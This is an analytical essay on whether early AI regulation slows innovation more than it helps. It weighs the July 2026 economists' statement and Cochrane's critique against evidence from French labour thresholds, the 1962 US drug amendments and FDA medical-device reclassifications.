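# Does AI regulation slow technological progress more than it helps? The record of past technology regulation

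## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Governments regulate most technologies that can hurt people, and firms and economists have long complained that the rules hold back progress. Opponents of early AI regulation argue that if rules are written now, while AI is changing fast, the lost progress would outweigh the harm prevented, partly because lawmakers cannot know where the technology is going. People made similar arguments about medicines, telephones, nuclear power and the internet, so we can check the claim against the record of those technologies.

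### The dispute of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers released a short, three-paragraph statement. The organisers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within days the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories differed in their politics and included Paul Krugman, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen.

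The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They say it could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. The risks include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include big gains in living standards. They argue that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of this change and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

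John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, answered on X that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and added that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

The signatories don't name a policy they want governments to adopt, and they never use the word "regulation", so readers supplied their own interpretations. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026), presented the statement as a call for regulation. Henderson, in *This is something*, also saw it that way, though more warily, because "steer" sounded a lot like government control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, saw a plea for better information from people who admit they lack it. Karpf, in *On the strategic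 function of anodyne statements*, saw a request for research funding.

The signatories disagree among themselves. Daron Acemoglu of MIT wants AI redirected away from replacing workers and calls this a first priority. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, also signed, but argues in *Regulating AI* that regulators can rarely predict whether an advance will replace jobs, and that making innovators ask permission would slow progress. On the Cato Institute's podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, the host Ryan Bourne said that at least two signatories favour making companies convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. Even proposals about jobs vary widely, and some, such as a stronger safety net, would not restrict AI at all. Brookings (2026) sorted proposals on AI and work into "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers and workers, "buffers" such as the safety net, and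 more basic "shifts".

So Cochrane was attacking one reading of the statement, and some of its signers would reject that reading too. The dispute is still useful because Cochrane's side makes a definite argument that we can analyze.

### Five premises

The case against early regulation comes down to five premises. Different writers lean on different ones.

1. Rules reduce innovation. Money that a firm spends on compliance does not go into research, and a firm that doubts it will win approval may never start. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) reports the version that the US vice president, JD Vance, gave at an AI summit: the European Union is "late to the race" because of its digital rules.

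2. The innovation lost is worth more than the harm avoided. Furman lists what slower AI might cost: cancer deaths because drug discovery came late, crashes that self-driving cars would have prevented, pupils who go without a personal tutor.

3. Lawmakers cannot foresee the technology or its harms. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, the fullest recent legal defence of this position, describes regulators "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized".

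4. Mistaken early rules are hard to undo. Firms build around them, and the firms that profit from them lobby to keep them. The reviewers in the Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) call this path dependency: choices made in ignorance limit what better-informed people can do later. They would confine anticipatory action to a horizon of three or four years at most.

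5. Governments and courts can deal with harms once they appear, so waiting is cheap. Cochrane made this case in a 2024 essay that Sooran, in *Cochrane's Law*, quotes at length. With looms, cars and aeroplanes, Cochrane wrote, there was always time to learn and correct.

Much of the public debate is about the first premise, which Vance asserts and Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, disputes for digital rules. Resolving that dispute would settle little, because some innovation is not worth having. *Regulation and Innovation* gives the example of handguns that people can make on a 3D printer. If a country passes a law to discourage better printable guns, the law is meant to reduce innovation. A critic would have to show that it also blocks useful work on 3D printing or on guns, and that this loss outweighs the law's benefits.

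A little algebra shows which premises carry the conclusion. Few opponents want governments to do nothing for ever, so the comparison is between acting early and acting later. Let L be the value of the innovation that an early rule would prevent or delay. Let D be the harm that would happen before a later rule or court judgment took hold, including any damage that nobody could then reverse. Let s be the share of that harm which the early rule would really stop. Waiting is better when

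L > s × D

The premise that rules reduce innovation establishes only that L is greater than zero. The premise that the lost innovation outweighs the harm is the inequality itself, so the argument requires it. Lawmakers' ignorance makes s smaller, and it may also make L larger, because a badly designed rule blocks things lawmakers didn't intend to block. If mistakes are hard to undo, L keeps growing for years after everyone has noticed them. The premise that waiting does little harm implies that D is small.

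Some invented figures show how the choice between acting early and waiting can depend on D, even when the cost to innovation stays the same. Say an early rule costs buyers $10 billion in delayed products and would stop half of the harm that comes before anyone could respond. If that harm is $4 billion, the rule saves $2 billion, so waiting is better by $8 billion. If the harm is $40 billion, the rule saves $20 billion, so acting early is better by $10 billion.

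An opponent could do without the premise that waiting does little harm only by setting s close to zero, and so claiming that early rules would prevent almost none of the harm. That is a much stronger claim than saying that forecasts are poor. If the possible harm is very large, even a clumsy rule that prevents a tenth of it could be worth having.

Andrew McAfee, a long-time co-author of the statement's lead organiser, Erik Brynjolfsson, edited the statement in the geekway post *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. McAfee kept much of the text but replaced its references to guardrails and steering with a call to build the capabilities "needed to respond quickly and effectively". Anton Korinek, another organiser, argued against waiting in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement, saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, that AI may give them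 only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Both expect large benefits from AI, but they disagree about how much damage can build up before anyone responds.

The answer probably depends on which harm one has in mind. Noah Smith also declined to sign, explaining in the Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that the statement names no policy and that a signature might seem to endorse whatever proposals came later. Smith further argues that steering AI would fail, since nobody can predict whether an invention will replace workers or help them. Smith thinks doing nothing may be the right move for the economy, but calls AI a very severe security threat on which governments must act. These views are consistent, because a government can pay for retraining, wage subsidies and cash transfers after people lose their jobs,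 roughly as Furman recommends, but has no comparable remedy for some security disasters. A person can reasonably think that waiting does little harm in one case but not in the other, and a single verdict on "AI regulation" hides that distinction.

### Frontier AI and the kinds of rule

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, at very high cost. On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane imagined a firm putting $100 billion into a model with a half-life of about six months. Because newer models soon surpass today's, a rule that names today's frontier models soon covers ordinary ones. Rules for frontier AI apply to a handful of developers, whereas a rule about software that screens job applicants applies to thousands of employers who have never trained a model.

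The rules themselves come in several kinds, and they burden a firm in quite different ways.

| Kind of rule | What it involves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A regulator must agree before the firm may sell | A new prescription medicine |
| Performance standard | The product must reach a set result; the maker chooses the method | A child's car seat that must protect a dummy in a crash test |
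| Disclosure | The firm must publish or report certain facts | The ingredients list on a packet of biscuits |
| Liability | The firm must compensate people its product injures | A customer who sues the maker of a kettle that caught fire |
| Control of prices and entry | The government decides who may sell, and at what price | A city that limits taxi licences and sets fares |

Lawyers call approval an ex ante rule because a firm must get it before selling anything. A performance standard is usually ex ante too. Liability is ex post because it applies after the harm occurs.

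Some regulation requires approval before a product is released. Other rules let a company release its AI model without waiting for permission, but require it to disclose its test results or pay for any damage. Participants in the AI debate often argue as if approval were the only kind of regulation. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, writes that policymakers must choose between treating a new system as guilty until proven innocent (the precautionary principle) and treating it as innocent until proven guilty ("permissionless innovation"). Approval resembles the first default, but we can infer little about disclosure or liability rules from evidence that approval delays products.

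The same caution applies to control of prices and entry. In the passages that Sooran quotes, Cochrane points to telephones, airlines, broadcasting and trucking, where deregulation from the 1970s showed how much the old rules had stifled newcomers. The airline case is a good one, but there the US government gave up control of fares, routes and permission to compete while continuing to certify aircraft as safe. Safety tests for frontier AI are closer to that certification than to the controls it gave up.

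### Any regulation, early regulation and bad regulation

"Regulation" can be defined narrowly or broadly. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) uses it mainly for rules that set minimum standards for products or govern behaviour in a market, and leaves aside taxes, subsidies and bankruptcy law. In the broader sense, it covers any law that limits what firms do, and even opponents of AI regulation want some laws of that kind. Dickinson, for example, would leave new technology to the law of injury, contract and fraud, which courts already apply to everyone. Companies would not need approval before selling a product, but they could still be held liable for what they sold.

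Almost no one in this dispute opposes all regulation. Cochrane accepts rules "where necessary" once people understand a problem, and concludes the 2024 essay, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *AI, Society, and Democracy*, by calling on institutions to detect problems and remedy them as they occur. But this position can become stronger when condensed, as in Sooran's law that we should not regulate a new technology until there is enough experience to understand its full impact. Under that condition, the time to regulate would never come, since historians, as Cochrane notes in the same essay, still cannot agree whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy.

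Early regulation means rules lawmakers make before a technology is in wide use, or before anyone has measured its harms well. McAfee calls this "upstream governance". Earliness is a matter of degree. A rule on models that nobody has built yet is earlier than a rule on chatbots that people already use every day.

Objecting that a regulation is bad is different from objecting that it came too early, since a rule can be badly designed at any date. Meyers and de Streel find that regulation tends to help innovation when it corrects a real market failure and leaves firms free to choose their methods, and tends to hurt when it raises barriers to entry or protects established companies. (Their project had support or input from several members of their research centre, including Amazon and Microsoft, and from some regulators.) If they are right, a study showing that one badly designed law did damage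 is a reason to draft the next one better. It is evidence against acting early only if the law was badly designed because it came early.

Dickinson has a case study in which the effects of early legislation are hard to separate from those of loose wording. In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to catch people who broke into government computers. Ten years later it extended the Act to practically any machine on the internet and let private parties sue under it. The Act made it an offence to "exceed authorized access", a phrase so loose that an employee who checked personal email at work might have broken federal law. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The case study is strong evidence that legal mistakes last, but weaker evidence against legislating early, because Congress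 widened the Act's reach a decade after passing it and much of the damage came from loose wording that could have been tightened in 1986.

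## How to tell whether a rule slows progress

People who say that a rule slowed progress can mean at least four different things.

- Firms make fewer inventions. They do less research, and some products never exist.
- Firms make inventions of a different kind. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* compares exhibits at two world's fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, from countries with and without patent laws. It finds no evidence that patent laws raised the amount of invention. But where inventors could not get patents, they concentrated on fields in which they could keep their methods secret, such as food processing and scientific instruments.
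- Different firms do the inventing. The evidence review *Regulation and Innovation* lists a study by Thomas of drug regulation in the US and UK between 1960 and 1980. Research productivity fell at small firms, while large firms gained because they had fewer competitors.
- Buyers get the invention later. The product exists, but people go without it for some years, a loss that economists have tried to value for mobile phones.

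A government may want some of these effects, such as a move from faster engines to cleaner ones. The four effects can also offset each other, so a study that looks for only one can mislead. Kneller and Manderson's study of British manufacturers, covered in the same review, found that strict environmental rules reduced investment in innovation unrelated to the environment. Counting only green patents could therefore make a shift in effort look like an overall increase.

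### What patents, products and new firms tell us

Economists like to measure innovation with patents because they are easy to count and each one has a date, an owner and a technical field. But many inventors never apply for one. Moser (2012), in *Innovation without Patents*, found that 89% of the British exhibits at the 1851 Great Exhibition had no patent, and that the share varied widely between industries. More recently, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025), in *Patents to Products*, matched patents to consumer goods and found that more than half of product innovations came from firms that don't patent.

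Many patents also never lead to a product. *Patents to Products* (Moreira, Argente and Hanley, 2023), an earlier version of that work, estimated the share at 62%. Market leaders in particular use patents to keep competitors away. Researchers try to correct for this by giving more weight to patents that later inventors cite or that raise the owner's share price. Most patents score poorly on both measures, according to IESE's *Many of the patents companies file are useless* (2026).

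The choice of measure can change which country seems to be ahead in AI. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that China leads in AI patent grants, while the US produced 59 notable models in 2025 to China's 35. Model counts are also imperfect, because the research group Epoch AI decides by hand which models are notable and keeps adding to the list. An earlier edition of the chapter gave 2025 counts of 50 for the US and 30 for China.

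A count of new products is closer to what buyers receive. But it gives a new flavour of crisps the same weight as a new antibiotic, and a dangerous product the same weight as a useful one. It also leaves out improvements in production, such as when a factory halves the cost of making an existing product.

Counting new firms helps answer the narrower question of whether a rule shelters established companies. It is a poor measure of how much those companies invent. Fewer firms may also enter a market for good reasons, such as when a licensing rule keeps out sellers of fake medicines.

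### Compared with what?

These counts mean little without a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Suppose firms launch 40 new services in the year before a rule and 44 in the year after. If they would have launched 60 without the rule, it prevented 16 launches, even though the total rose.

Nobody can observe what firms would have introduced without a rule, so researchers look for a comparison, such as a period when the rules were lighter. Prieger's *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* uses a period when the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, applied lighter rules. Prieger modelled how often firms created a service separately from how long the regulator then delayed it. During the lighter period, firms created 60–99% more services than the model predicts they would have under the strict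 rules. Prieger estimates that over the whole study period, firms would have introduced 62% more services without the regulation.

The effect is large, and the design is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison. But if firms expected the strict rules to return, they may have rushed to release services before then, which would exaggerate the difference. Also, 62% more services doesn't mean 62% more value, because some of the services missing under the strict rules may have been trivial.

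Measuring a rule's benefits also requires estimating what would have happened without it. If accidents fall after a safety law, the law may be the cause, but people may also have been using the product less, or makers may already have been improving it.

### Fewer products, more value

Even with a perfect estimate of lost products, we would not know whether a rule was worth having. Imagine a market that launches 100 products a year, each worth $10 million to society before we count any harm. Five of them also cause $100 million of harm each. The government then introduces a safety review that stops four of the five dangerous products. The trouble and expense of the review also deter firms from launching 20 harmless ones.

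Launches drop from 100 to 76, or 24%. A critic could truthfully report that the review destroyed almost a quarter of the industry's innovation. Yet net value rises from $500 million to $660 million. Whether the review pays depends on how much harm each dangerous product does:

| Harm per dangerous product | Net value without review | Net value with review |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1,000m − $500m = $500m | $760m − $100m = $660m |
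| $60 million | $1,000m − $300m = $700m | $760m − $60m = $700m |
| $40 million | $1,000m − $200m = $800m | $760m − $40m = $720m |

The review costs $240 million (24 products at $10 million each) and prevents harm from four dangerous products, so it breaks even if each would have done $60 million of harm. In the notation of the earlier inequality, L is $240 million and s is 80%. If each dangerous product does $100 million of harm, D is $500 million and s × D is $400 million, so the review is worth having. If each does $40 million of harm, s × D is $160 million, which is less than L, so the review is not worth having.

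Launches fall by 24% in every row, so the launch count can't distinguish a good review from a bad one.

The example assumes that all products are equally valuable, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If one of the 20 harmless products that firms abandoned would have been worth $200 million, the loss rises to $430 million, and the review does more damage than good even when each dangerous product causes $100 million of harm. If the 20 were worth only $2 million each, the loss falls to $80 million, and the review's benefits exceed its losses by a wide margin in every row. So we need to know which inventions a rule discourages as well as how many.

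### French labour rules that begin at 50 employees

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) tried to answer both questions for one set of rules. Before 2018, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council to represent staff, share profits with them, spend a minimum share of revenue on training, and draw up a plan with the labour ministry before any collective dismissal (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021, *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*).

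The threshold is useful to researchers because French firms with 40 and 60 employees have a lot in common, whereas countries with strict and loose labour laws differ in many other ways. Aghion and colleagues used tax and patent records from 1994 to 2007 to follow 182,347 firms that began with 10 to 100 employees. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises again slightly less steeply.

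They also examined how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products grew. When a firm's market grew by 10%, its patents increased by about 1.1% on average. This pattern did not hold for firms with 45 to 49 employees, perhaps because they did not want the growth that a successful invention would bring.

The model behind the paper treats the rules as a tax on the profits of firms with 50 or more employees. Call the tax rate t, the profit on each product π, and the number of products at which a firm reaches 50 employees N. A firm one product short of the line earns (N − 1)π. If it invents one more product it earns Nπ(1 − t), because the tax now falls on everything it sells. Its gain from the invention is therefore

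Nπ(1 − t) − (N − 1)π = π(1 − tN)

A firm already well above the threshold gains π(1 − t) from an invention. By the paper's estimates, t is about 2.6% and N about 14, so the rules reduce the gain from an invention by about 2.6% at a large firm, but by roughly 36% at a firm just below the threshold.

The researchers inferred the 2.6% from the flatter slope above 50 employees, then used the model to work out the effect on the whole economy. They estimate that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7%, which takes annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. About four-fifths of the loss comes from firms inventing less at a given size, and only about a tenth from fewer new firms. The welfare loss is at least 2.2%, meaning that people are as badly off as if their consumption were 2.2% lower. That leaves out the losses from keeping productive firms small, which earlier research put at 1.3% to 3.4%. (A lower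 figure for innovation, 5.4%, also circulates. It comes from the 2021 working paper by Aghion and colleagues, which gave the same 2.2% for welfare.)

The 5.7% estimate is very uncertain. When the researchers drew new values for the two slopes 100,000 times within their margins of error, the middle half of the results ran from about 1% to 10.5%. The estimate also depends on how quickly research gets more expensive as a firm does more of it, and plausible assumptions give anything from 2.9% to 9.2%. The study also measures innovation by patents, and only 4,084 of the firms ever filed one.

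The researchers found the discouraging effect only among patents outside the 10% that later inventors cited most. A second test, which judged patents' novelty by their wording, gave a similar result. This makes sense if crossing the line is expensive, because a small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 isn't worth the cost, but a breakthrough may be. Firms near the line were also more likely to respond to new demand with patents on automation, which let them grow without hiring. Allowing for both minor and radical inventions lowers the estimated loss only a little, to 5.3% of innovation and 2.1% of welfare, since minor improvements are valuable too.

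I would not read this as a general law that regulation spares breakthroughs.

 

Griffith and Macartney, whom the paper cites, compared the subsidiaries of multinational firms across countries and found that strict employment protection reduced radical innovation but not minor innovation, the reverse of the French pattern. The French pattern may have more to do with the threshold than with labour law itself.

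Researchers also dispute whether firms that report 49 employees are really that small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt firm sizes from payroll records, which are hard to falsify. In these records, the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms that understated their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Works councils became much more common once firms declared 50 employees, but hardly more common once they actually had 50. Firms that understated their size later grew about as fast as the others, which suggests that many avoided the duties without limiting their growth.

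Aghion and colleagues reply that payroll data also contain errors, and that their estimate relies on comparing firms well below the 50-employee threshold with firms above it. They also found no similar flattening in British or American data. This is a reasonable defence of the 5.7% estimate, but a weaker defence of the dip just below 50. Askenazy's team found that firms which understate their size had weaker economic performance years earlier, so part of the dip may reflect which firms claim to have 49 employees.

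Even if the estimate is exactly right, it is weak evidence about safety rules. The French duties depend on headcount rather than on what a firm makes, so a company can't escape them by designing a safer product. In the 100-product market, such duties would discourage harmless launches without singling out the five dangerous ones. Their benefits are job security and a say for employees, which the researchers did not measure. The result is more relevant to AI laws that apply above a fixed company size or amount of computing power, since a developer just under the threshold would have a similar reason to stay there.

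### What the wider research has found

One study of one country's labour law can't show how regulation affects innovation in general. In 2025 the Innovation and Research Caucus, a British network of academics, reviewed the wider evidence for Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Its review, *Regulation and Innovation*, concludes that the effect depends on the type of rule and the industry.

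In telecommunications and digital technology, strict rules on prices and market access tended to go with less innovation. Information-security rules were an exception, because they created demand for security products. Drug regulation raised costs and caused delays, but it also certified quality, which some studies link to more innovation. In manufacturing, most studies of environmental and safety rules found positive effects, particularly in the long run. This fits the Porter hypothesis that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more inventive and competitive, although the evidence for it is mixed, according to the review.

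Liability rules, like premarket approval, can slow innovation. This matters because many opponents of premarket approval would rely on the courts instead. Strict liability may deter radical innovation because firms fear lawsuits, while moderate liability can encourage innovation by making buyers more confident in new products. A badly set liability rule could therefore slow breakthroughs the most.

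Adding up the studies for and against would be misleading because they measure different things, including patents, research spending, productivity and managers' opinions. One European study found that environmental rules increased patents but had no effect on productivity. A South Korean study found that companies with a favourable view of safety rules were more innovative, but this may be because innovative companies find such rules easier to meet.

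The review identifies three gaps in the research. Most studies cover established industries and a few much-studied rules, such as environmental law in manufacturing. Most also examine one rule in one sector, so there is little evidence on the combined effect of many rules. And few studies cover emerging sectors. The last gap is the biggest problem for the argument about early regulation, because early rules apply to emerging technologies and much of the best evidence comes from mature industries.

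### Why famous cases mislead

Because there is so little systematic evidence on young technologies, people argue from history and tend to choose cases whose outcomes they already know. Cochrane, for instance, chose the steam engine and nuclear power. Someone on the other side can choose a drug that injured thousands of people before regulators acted. These accounts may be accurate, but they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

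Suppose governments wrote 50 early rules, of which 40 made little difference, five prevented disasters and five crippled useful industries. An opponent of regulation could write a persuasive book about the five that crippled industries, and a supporter could write one about the five that prevented disasters. Hardly anyone would write about the other 40, so a reader of either book would get a badly wrong idea of what a typical early rule does.

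Some of the most important cases leave no record. If a rule discourages an inventor early on, nobody knows what the product would have been, so history understates the harm regulation does. It also understates the benefit, because an accident that a rule prevented leaves no victims and leads to no inquiry. We can't assume these errors cancel out.

Historians can reduce the problem by choosing cases before they look at the outcomes. For example, they could take every licensing law a country passed for a new technology in a given period and trace what followed each one, including the forgotten ones. A single famous case is still useful for studying how a rule caused delay or prevented harm, and for checking whether the same conditions hold for another technology.

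## Approval before sale: medicines and medical devices

Medicines and medical devices are the best-studied case of approval before sale, the kind of rule some people now propose for frontier AI models.

A regulator that decides which products may be sold can err by approving a harmful product or by rejecting or delaying a good one. Because test results are never perfect, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Imagine 100 new drugs, 80 good and 20 bad. Under a lenient standard, the regulator might approve 12 of the bad drugs and reject four of the good ones. Under a strict standard, it might approve only two bad drugs but reject 24 good ones. The strict standard blocks ten more bad drugs but also blocks 20 more good ones, so it is better only if the average bad drug does more than twice as much harm as the average good drug does good. Longer trials can reduce both wrong approvals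 and wrong rejections by making the results more reliable, but they delay every good drug.

People notice the approval of a harmful drug much more easily than the delay of a useful one. Victims of a harmful drug know what they took, but when someone dies because a drug was not yet on sale, the family usually has no idea that a treatment existed. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because they may have to explain a harmful approval to Congress but seldom have to explain asking for another year of trials. Manufacturers do know which products they can't sell, though, and they complain. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes two opposite complaints, that the US approved drugs too readily and that it rejected them too readily. Researchers who tried to find out which was right got an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policymakers.

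### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

One of Frances Kelsey's first tasks at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was to review Kevadon, a sedative better known as thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, but Kelsey asked for more data. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. The FDA estimates that thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Even without approval, about 20,000 US patients had taken the drug in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

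Congress already had a bill to tighten drug regulation, and in July 1962 news of Kelsey's decision won it public support. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October. US law already required firms to show that a new drug was safe. The amendments also required substantial evidence that the drug works for the use on its label, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Global Health NOW explains that this evidence had to come from "adequate and well controlled" studies, and that firms had to report serious side effects after a drug went on sale.

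The new requirement to prove that a drug works was poorly matched to the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old safety rule. Larger trials might have exposed the danger sooner, but only if they had included pregnant women. Thalidomide is therefore strong evidence for checking a drug's safety before sale, but much weaker evidence for requiring proof that it works. Economists have argued mostly about the second requirement.

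### Peltzman's estimate and the objections to it

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of what the amendments had cost. According to his counts, reproduced in Stanford University lecture notes, firms introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs built on a compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16, about 60% lower. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of old compounds, fell from 298 a year to 94.

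According to a sympathetic profile, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman also concluded that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug and that weaker competition cost buyers an extra $50 million a year. He put the net cost, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, at $300–400 million a year. He also found that ineffective drugs were as common among new drugs as they had been before the amendments. This last finding, if correct, is the most damaging, because a law that mainly blocked useless drugs should have reduced their share of new drugs. An unchanged share would mean that the law blocked good and bad drugs in about equal proportion.

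Critics replied that other changes at about the same time could explain the decline. Chemists may have run short of easy discoveries after the productive 1950s. But that would normally cause a gradual decline, and the four-year averages fell suddenly, from 39, 42 and 44 new chemical entities a year before the amendments to 17 and 15 after them. The thalidomide scare is a better rival explanation because it coincided with the law. It would have made firms and doctors more careful about new drugs even if Congress had done nothing.

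Drug research also became less productive in Britain, where firms faced lighter regulation, but the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that the amendments caused only part of the American decline.

The value of the missing drugs is also uncertain. Before 1962, firms could sell a drug without a controlled trial showing that it worked, so it was hard to tell which older drugs were useless, and any comparison with newer ones is unreliable. The trials were also valuable in themselves, because doctors who know which of two drugs works better can treat patients better with the same number of drugs. A count of new products leaves out this benefit.

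Later evidence strengthens the case that regulation delayed new drugs. By 1976 it cost about $24 million to develop a new drug, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a Cato Institute article. Development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. Critics called the result the "drug lag". In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that regulation had been a major cause of the higher costs and risks, and that innovation had become concentrated in large multinational firms.

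Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* examines two recent cases in which the US made approval easier. After 2017 it lowered the barriers to selling generic drugs, and more firms entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper generics discourage some research into new drugs, but Mulligan estimates that buyers gained more than they lost. In 2020 the FDA approved Covid vaccines unusually fast, with enormous net benefits, which shows how much harm a delay can do while a disease is spreading. The vaccines still went through approval, though, and the manufacturers ran large trials first.

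### What happened when the FDA eased its rules for devices

The 1962 amendments applied to all new drugs at once, so researchers had no unaffected American drugs for comparison. Medical devices offer a better comparison. Since 1976 the FDA has sorted them into thousands of types, each in one of three classes, and it sometimes moves one type to a less strictly regulated class while leaving similar types where they are. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses these moves to study the effects of approval.

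| Class | Before the firm may sell | Average cost of FDA requirements | Share of device types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Usually just register its facility | Small | 41% | Tongue depressor |
| II, moderate risk | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one | $24 million and a ten-month delay | 56% | Daily-wear soft contact lens |
| III, high risk | Win full approval, usually with clinical trials | $75 million | 2% | Coronary stent |

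The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young firms, which had some reason to exaggerate. The delay in Class III can be long. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main trial took a median of three years for 27 innovative devices. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) explains that brand-name drugs face requirements similar to those for Class III devices, while generic drugs face requirements closer to those for Class II.

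Rogers compared the change in patents for each reclassified device type with the change for types that had not been reclassified. In 1994, for example, the FDA announced that daily-wear soft contact lenses would move from Class III to Class II, while extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III. If patents rose by 15 a year for daily-wear lenses and by five for extended-wear lenses, the estimated effect would be ten a year. Rogers also used two other comparison groups: types that the FDA reclassified later, and types that had similar numbers of patents beforehand. Rogers prefers the 
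second of these. Firms could not easily predict reclassifications. The contact lens decision took about ten years because much of the evidence for it was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

When medical devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by about 140%, or 12 a year from a base of eight, and submissions of new devices to the FDA rose by about 315%, or three a year from a base of one. Entry by new firms rose by 600%, from one every 14 years to one every two. Submissions jumped immediately, probably because some products were already ready. Patents climbed over several years, which is consistent with firms starting new research. The firms with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50%.

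These figures rest on only 12 device types, and the safety results are less reassuring than the paper's summary suggests. Rogers reports no consistent change in serious adverse events, but in the preferred comparison, reports of hospitalization rose by about three a year per device type, from a base of one every four years. The other two comparisons give similar increases with wider margins of error. The increase may simply reflect more people using the devices. Rogers could match only three of the 12 types to records of medical procedures, too few to tell whether each use had become riskier.

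The moves from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998, had a smaller effect. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, from about seven a year to 13. Total patents rose by 62%, although in the preferred comparison that could be due to chance. Rogers reports a 32% fall in the price of procedures using these devices, but the estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27%. That estimate relies on an AI model to link procedures to devices. Using links made by professional medical coders, the fall is about 13%.

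Rogers estimates that hospitalisations after these moves were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths probably fell too. Fiedler pointed out in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, that the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' own reports in 1996, the same year that many of these devices moved. The effect of the new reports shows in the main estimate, a reduction of 1.77 reported hospitalisations a year, which is larger than the 0.14 a year that the average device type had before the moves. Reports must therefore have risen sharply among the comparison devices and much less among the ones that moved, either because the latter became safer or because the new reporting affected the two groups differently.

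Rogers accepts that the change in reporting inflated the estimate, but found that reports from hospitals and other non-manufacturer sources also fell. Recalls of the deregulated devices began to fall about seven years after the moves, eventually reaching about half the level of the comparison group. The estimate therefore seems fairly reliable on the direction of the result but not on its size.

### Liability in place of approval

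Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them, which Rogers attributes mainly to the threat of lawsuits. In the early 1990s, a firm that had cleared a Class II device with the FDA could often use the clearance as a defence when an injured patient sued. A firm selling a Class I device had no such defence, so moving a device to Class I removed the review but also exposed the manufacturer to lawsuits.

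Rogers sets this out in a model, which is simple if we leave out the cost of raising money. Under FDA review, a firm does the amount of safety work that the rules require, x̄, and gains nothing by doing more. Once patients can sue, the firm chooses its own amount of safety work, x, to minimise

cx + T × D(x)

Here c is the cost of each unit of safety work, D(x) is the damages the firm expects to pay each year, and T is the number of years the product will sell, with later years counting for less. The firm will do more than the FDA required if one unit of work beyond x̄ would save it more than c in damages. So removing the review improves safety where the required level was low and expected damages are high, but could make it worse where damages are low, perhaps because the law caps them.

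Bankruptcy weakens the incentive to avoid lawsuits. A firm with $5 million in assets that loses a $50 million case pays $5 million and closes, so it has little reason to spend money to avoid the other $45 million in damages. Consistent with this, after deregulation large firms became much more likely to patent safety improvements, and serious events fell less at small firms. This is a problem for proposals to replace approval with lawsuits, because small firms also increased their patenting the most. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their products.

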